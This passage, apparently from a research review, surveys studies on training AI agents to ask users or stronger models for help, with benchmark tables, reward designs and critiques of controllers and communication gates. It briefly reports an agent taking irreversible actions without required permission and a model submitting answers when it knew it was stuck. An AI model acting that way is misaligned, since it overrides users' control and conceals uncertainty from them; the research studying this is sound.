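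With all the information supplied, the four models tested this way solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 67% to 85% of the software tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to ask for it, the results were far worse:

| Model | Tasks passed | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29% | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27% | 36% | 50% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 39% | 48% | 43% |
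| Kimi K2.6 | 15% | 62% | 29% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 53% | 25% | 34% |

GPT-5.4 asked fewer than two questions per task, while Gemini asked almost seven on database tasks, many of them too broad. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognized that it was stuck but submitted an answer instead of asking. Newer models may do much better. GPT-5.5's pass rate on software tasks was 32%, up from 1% for GPT-5.4.

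Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B to ask. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that targeted a new blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it gained points equal to the fraction of blockers it had found. In a task with four blockers, a useful question therefore adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points, and asking raises the expected score whenever the chance of hitting a new blocker is above 0.1/0.65, or about 15%. That threshold is low, and the penalty should probably be larger if each question interrupts a busy person.

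The training improved precision, recall and the share of tasks passed, although passing earned no reward. Training only on database tasks or only on software tasks also improved the model's questions on the other type, but by less than on the type it was trained on. The researchers conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect gaps it can't resolve alone.

The evidence for that conclusion is limited. Each test had only 30 tasks, and both types used the same question tool and the same kinds of blockers. Every training task also had several blockers, so the model was never trained on requests that needed no questions and might interrupt users too often when their instructions are clear.

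### Learning to buy advice from a larger model

In *Learning to Ask*, a model with 7 billion parameters can send one question per problem to a larger model. The larger model receives only the question, so asking takes little compute even after long reasoning. Before training, the small model often asked less on harder problems, left necessary details out of its questions, and got worse results on the problems where it asked.

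Kim and colleagues trained the decision and the question separately:

1. **Whether to ask.** The small model attempts each training problem 16 times alone. If it succeeds 12 times or fewer, the problem counts as one that needs advice. The model earns a reward for asking on these problems and for not asking on the others.
2. **How to ask.** A second small model learns to write the question. It earns a reward only if the question makes sense on its own, the reply fits a token limit and the final answer is right.
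3. **How to use the reply.** The first model trains on the whole process. Before the call, its reward depends mainly on whether it should ask. After the call, it depends only on the final answer. A reward for right answers alone could have led it to ask on almost every problem.

After training, the model asked the larger model for help on about 20% of problems from a moderately hard math set and 85% of problems from the AIME, a difficult competition. It also tended to ask earlier on harder math problems, although no reward depended on when it asked. At the same cost, it generally solved more math and coding problems than systems that hand whole problems to the larger model.

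On one set of competition problems, it even beat a router that knew in hindsight which of the two models did better on each problem. Such a router has to give the whole problem to one model, while advice lets the small model combine its own work with the advisor's.

The labels in the first step measure the risk of failure, not the value of help. They amount to a confidence threshold of 75%, and they train the model to ask even about problems the advisor can't solve. This may waste few calls with a strong advisor but could waste many with a weaker one.

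### Learning when to leave the agent alone

Running an agent from the same point with and without help measures the value of help directly, as in the data for DIAL's gate. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) did this on ToolSandbox with up to four options: ask the user, search, take a reversible action, or take an irreversible one. They copied the environment at 1,036 decision points, tried every available option for one turn, and then let the agent finish. They used the 3,115 outcomes to train a small controller to pick the option with the best combination of success, cost and safety.

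When the controller stayed in charge throughout, it overrode the agent at 93% of decision points and lowered the average score by 7.1 points out of 100. The researchers then added a rule that the agent takes over for the rest of the task once the controller proposes the same option three times in a row. The share of overrides fell to 23%, and the score rose to 3.4 points above what the agent scored alone. The training data may explain the difference, since each outcome shows the effect of one override followed by the agent's normal behavior, which provides little evidence about the effect of ten overrides in a row.

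On 89 new task families, the controller raised the average score by 5.8 points for a 4-billion-parameter agent, 2.2 for an 8-billion one and 2.5 for a 14-billion one. Results varied so much between families that the first two gains could be chance. The experiments also couldn't show that the learned choices were better than a fixed schedule with about as many overrides. The agent took irreversible actions without the required permission more often, even though the training penalized this, so the controller isn't suitable as a safety check.

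The labels were unstable too. When Liu and colleagues repeated the labeling three times, the best option changed at 345 of 725 decision points. Because they had run each option only once per labeling, many labels probably reflected luck.

In *Ask on Demand* (2026), agents work on the same task in parallel and can ask each other what they have found. A small gate approves or denies each request. To train it, the researchers replayed each recorded request both approved and denied, and compared the team's final results. They repeated each comparison 5 to 20 times to reduce the noise. The gate learned to approve requests that improved the result, or that saved tokens without changing it.

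On AppWorld, teams of three completed 53.9% of tasks without communication, 56.7% when every request was approved, and 62.8% with the trained gate. An untrained version of the gate reached 57.5%, so most of the improvement came from learning which requests to approve. On WebShop, the trained gate raised the success rate by only 1.5 points over approving every request.

### When the price or the helper changes

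Most of these methods build the penalty for asking for help into the model's training, so the model can't adjust when the penalty changes. Min and colleagues can reuse their recorded data for a new budget, but they have to fine-tune the final model again. They also predicted use less accurately when the penalty was low, expecting 1.1 calls per task when the agent made 2.2. Kim and colleagues trained a separate question writer for each of six limits on the advisor's reply. The trained uncertainty marker described earlier has the same limitation, because its rewards fix the threshold.

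Putting the price in the prompt is only a partial solution, because some of the models that You et al. fine-tuned on stated consultation prices did not generalize to prices higher than those in training. If prices change often, it is probably safer to train a model to estimate the benefit of help and let a program subtract the price.

A model trained to ask one advisor for help can still benefit from some others. When Kim and colleagues replaced the advisor with models from other developers, the small model generally kept much of its gain without retraining. Advisors that reason at length before answering were less reliable substitutes. They sometimes reached the token limit before finishing, and the small model did much worse if the system withheld their incomplete reasoning.

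The gate from *Ask on Demand* also worked without retraining for a much smaller agent and for teams of up to nine agents, though each benchmark had its own gate. A team of seven agents completed 64.2% of AppWorld tasks, compared with 52.5% without communication.

Min and colleagues also replaced the better model with a search over several candidate actions and trained a new policy to decide when to call it. At 1.4 calls per task, that policy solved 45% of the harder tasks and random timing solved 43%, a difference of one task. Even though the policy was trained for the search, good timing helped much less than it had with the better model.
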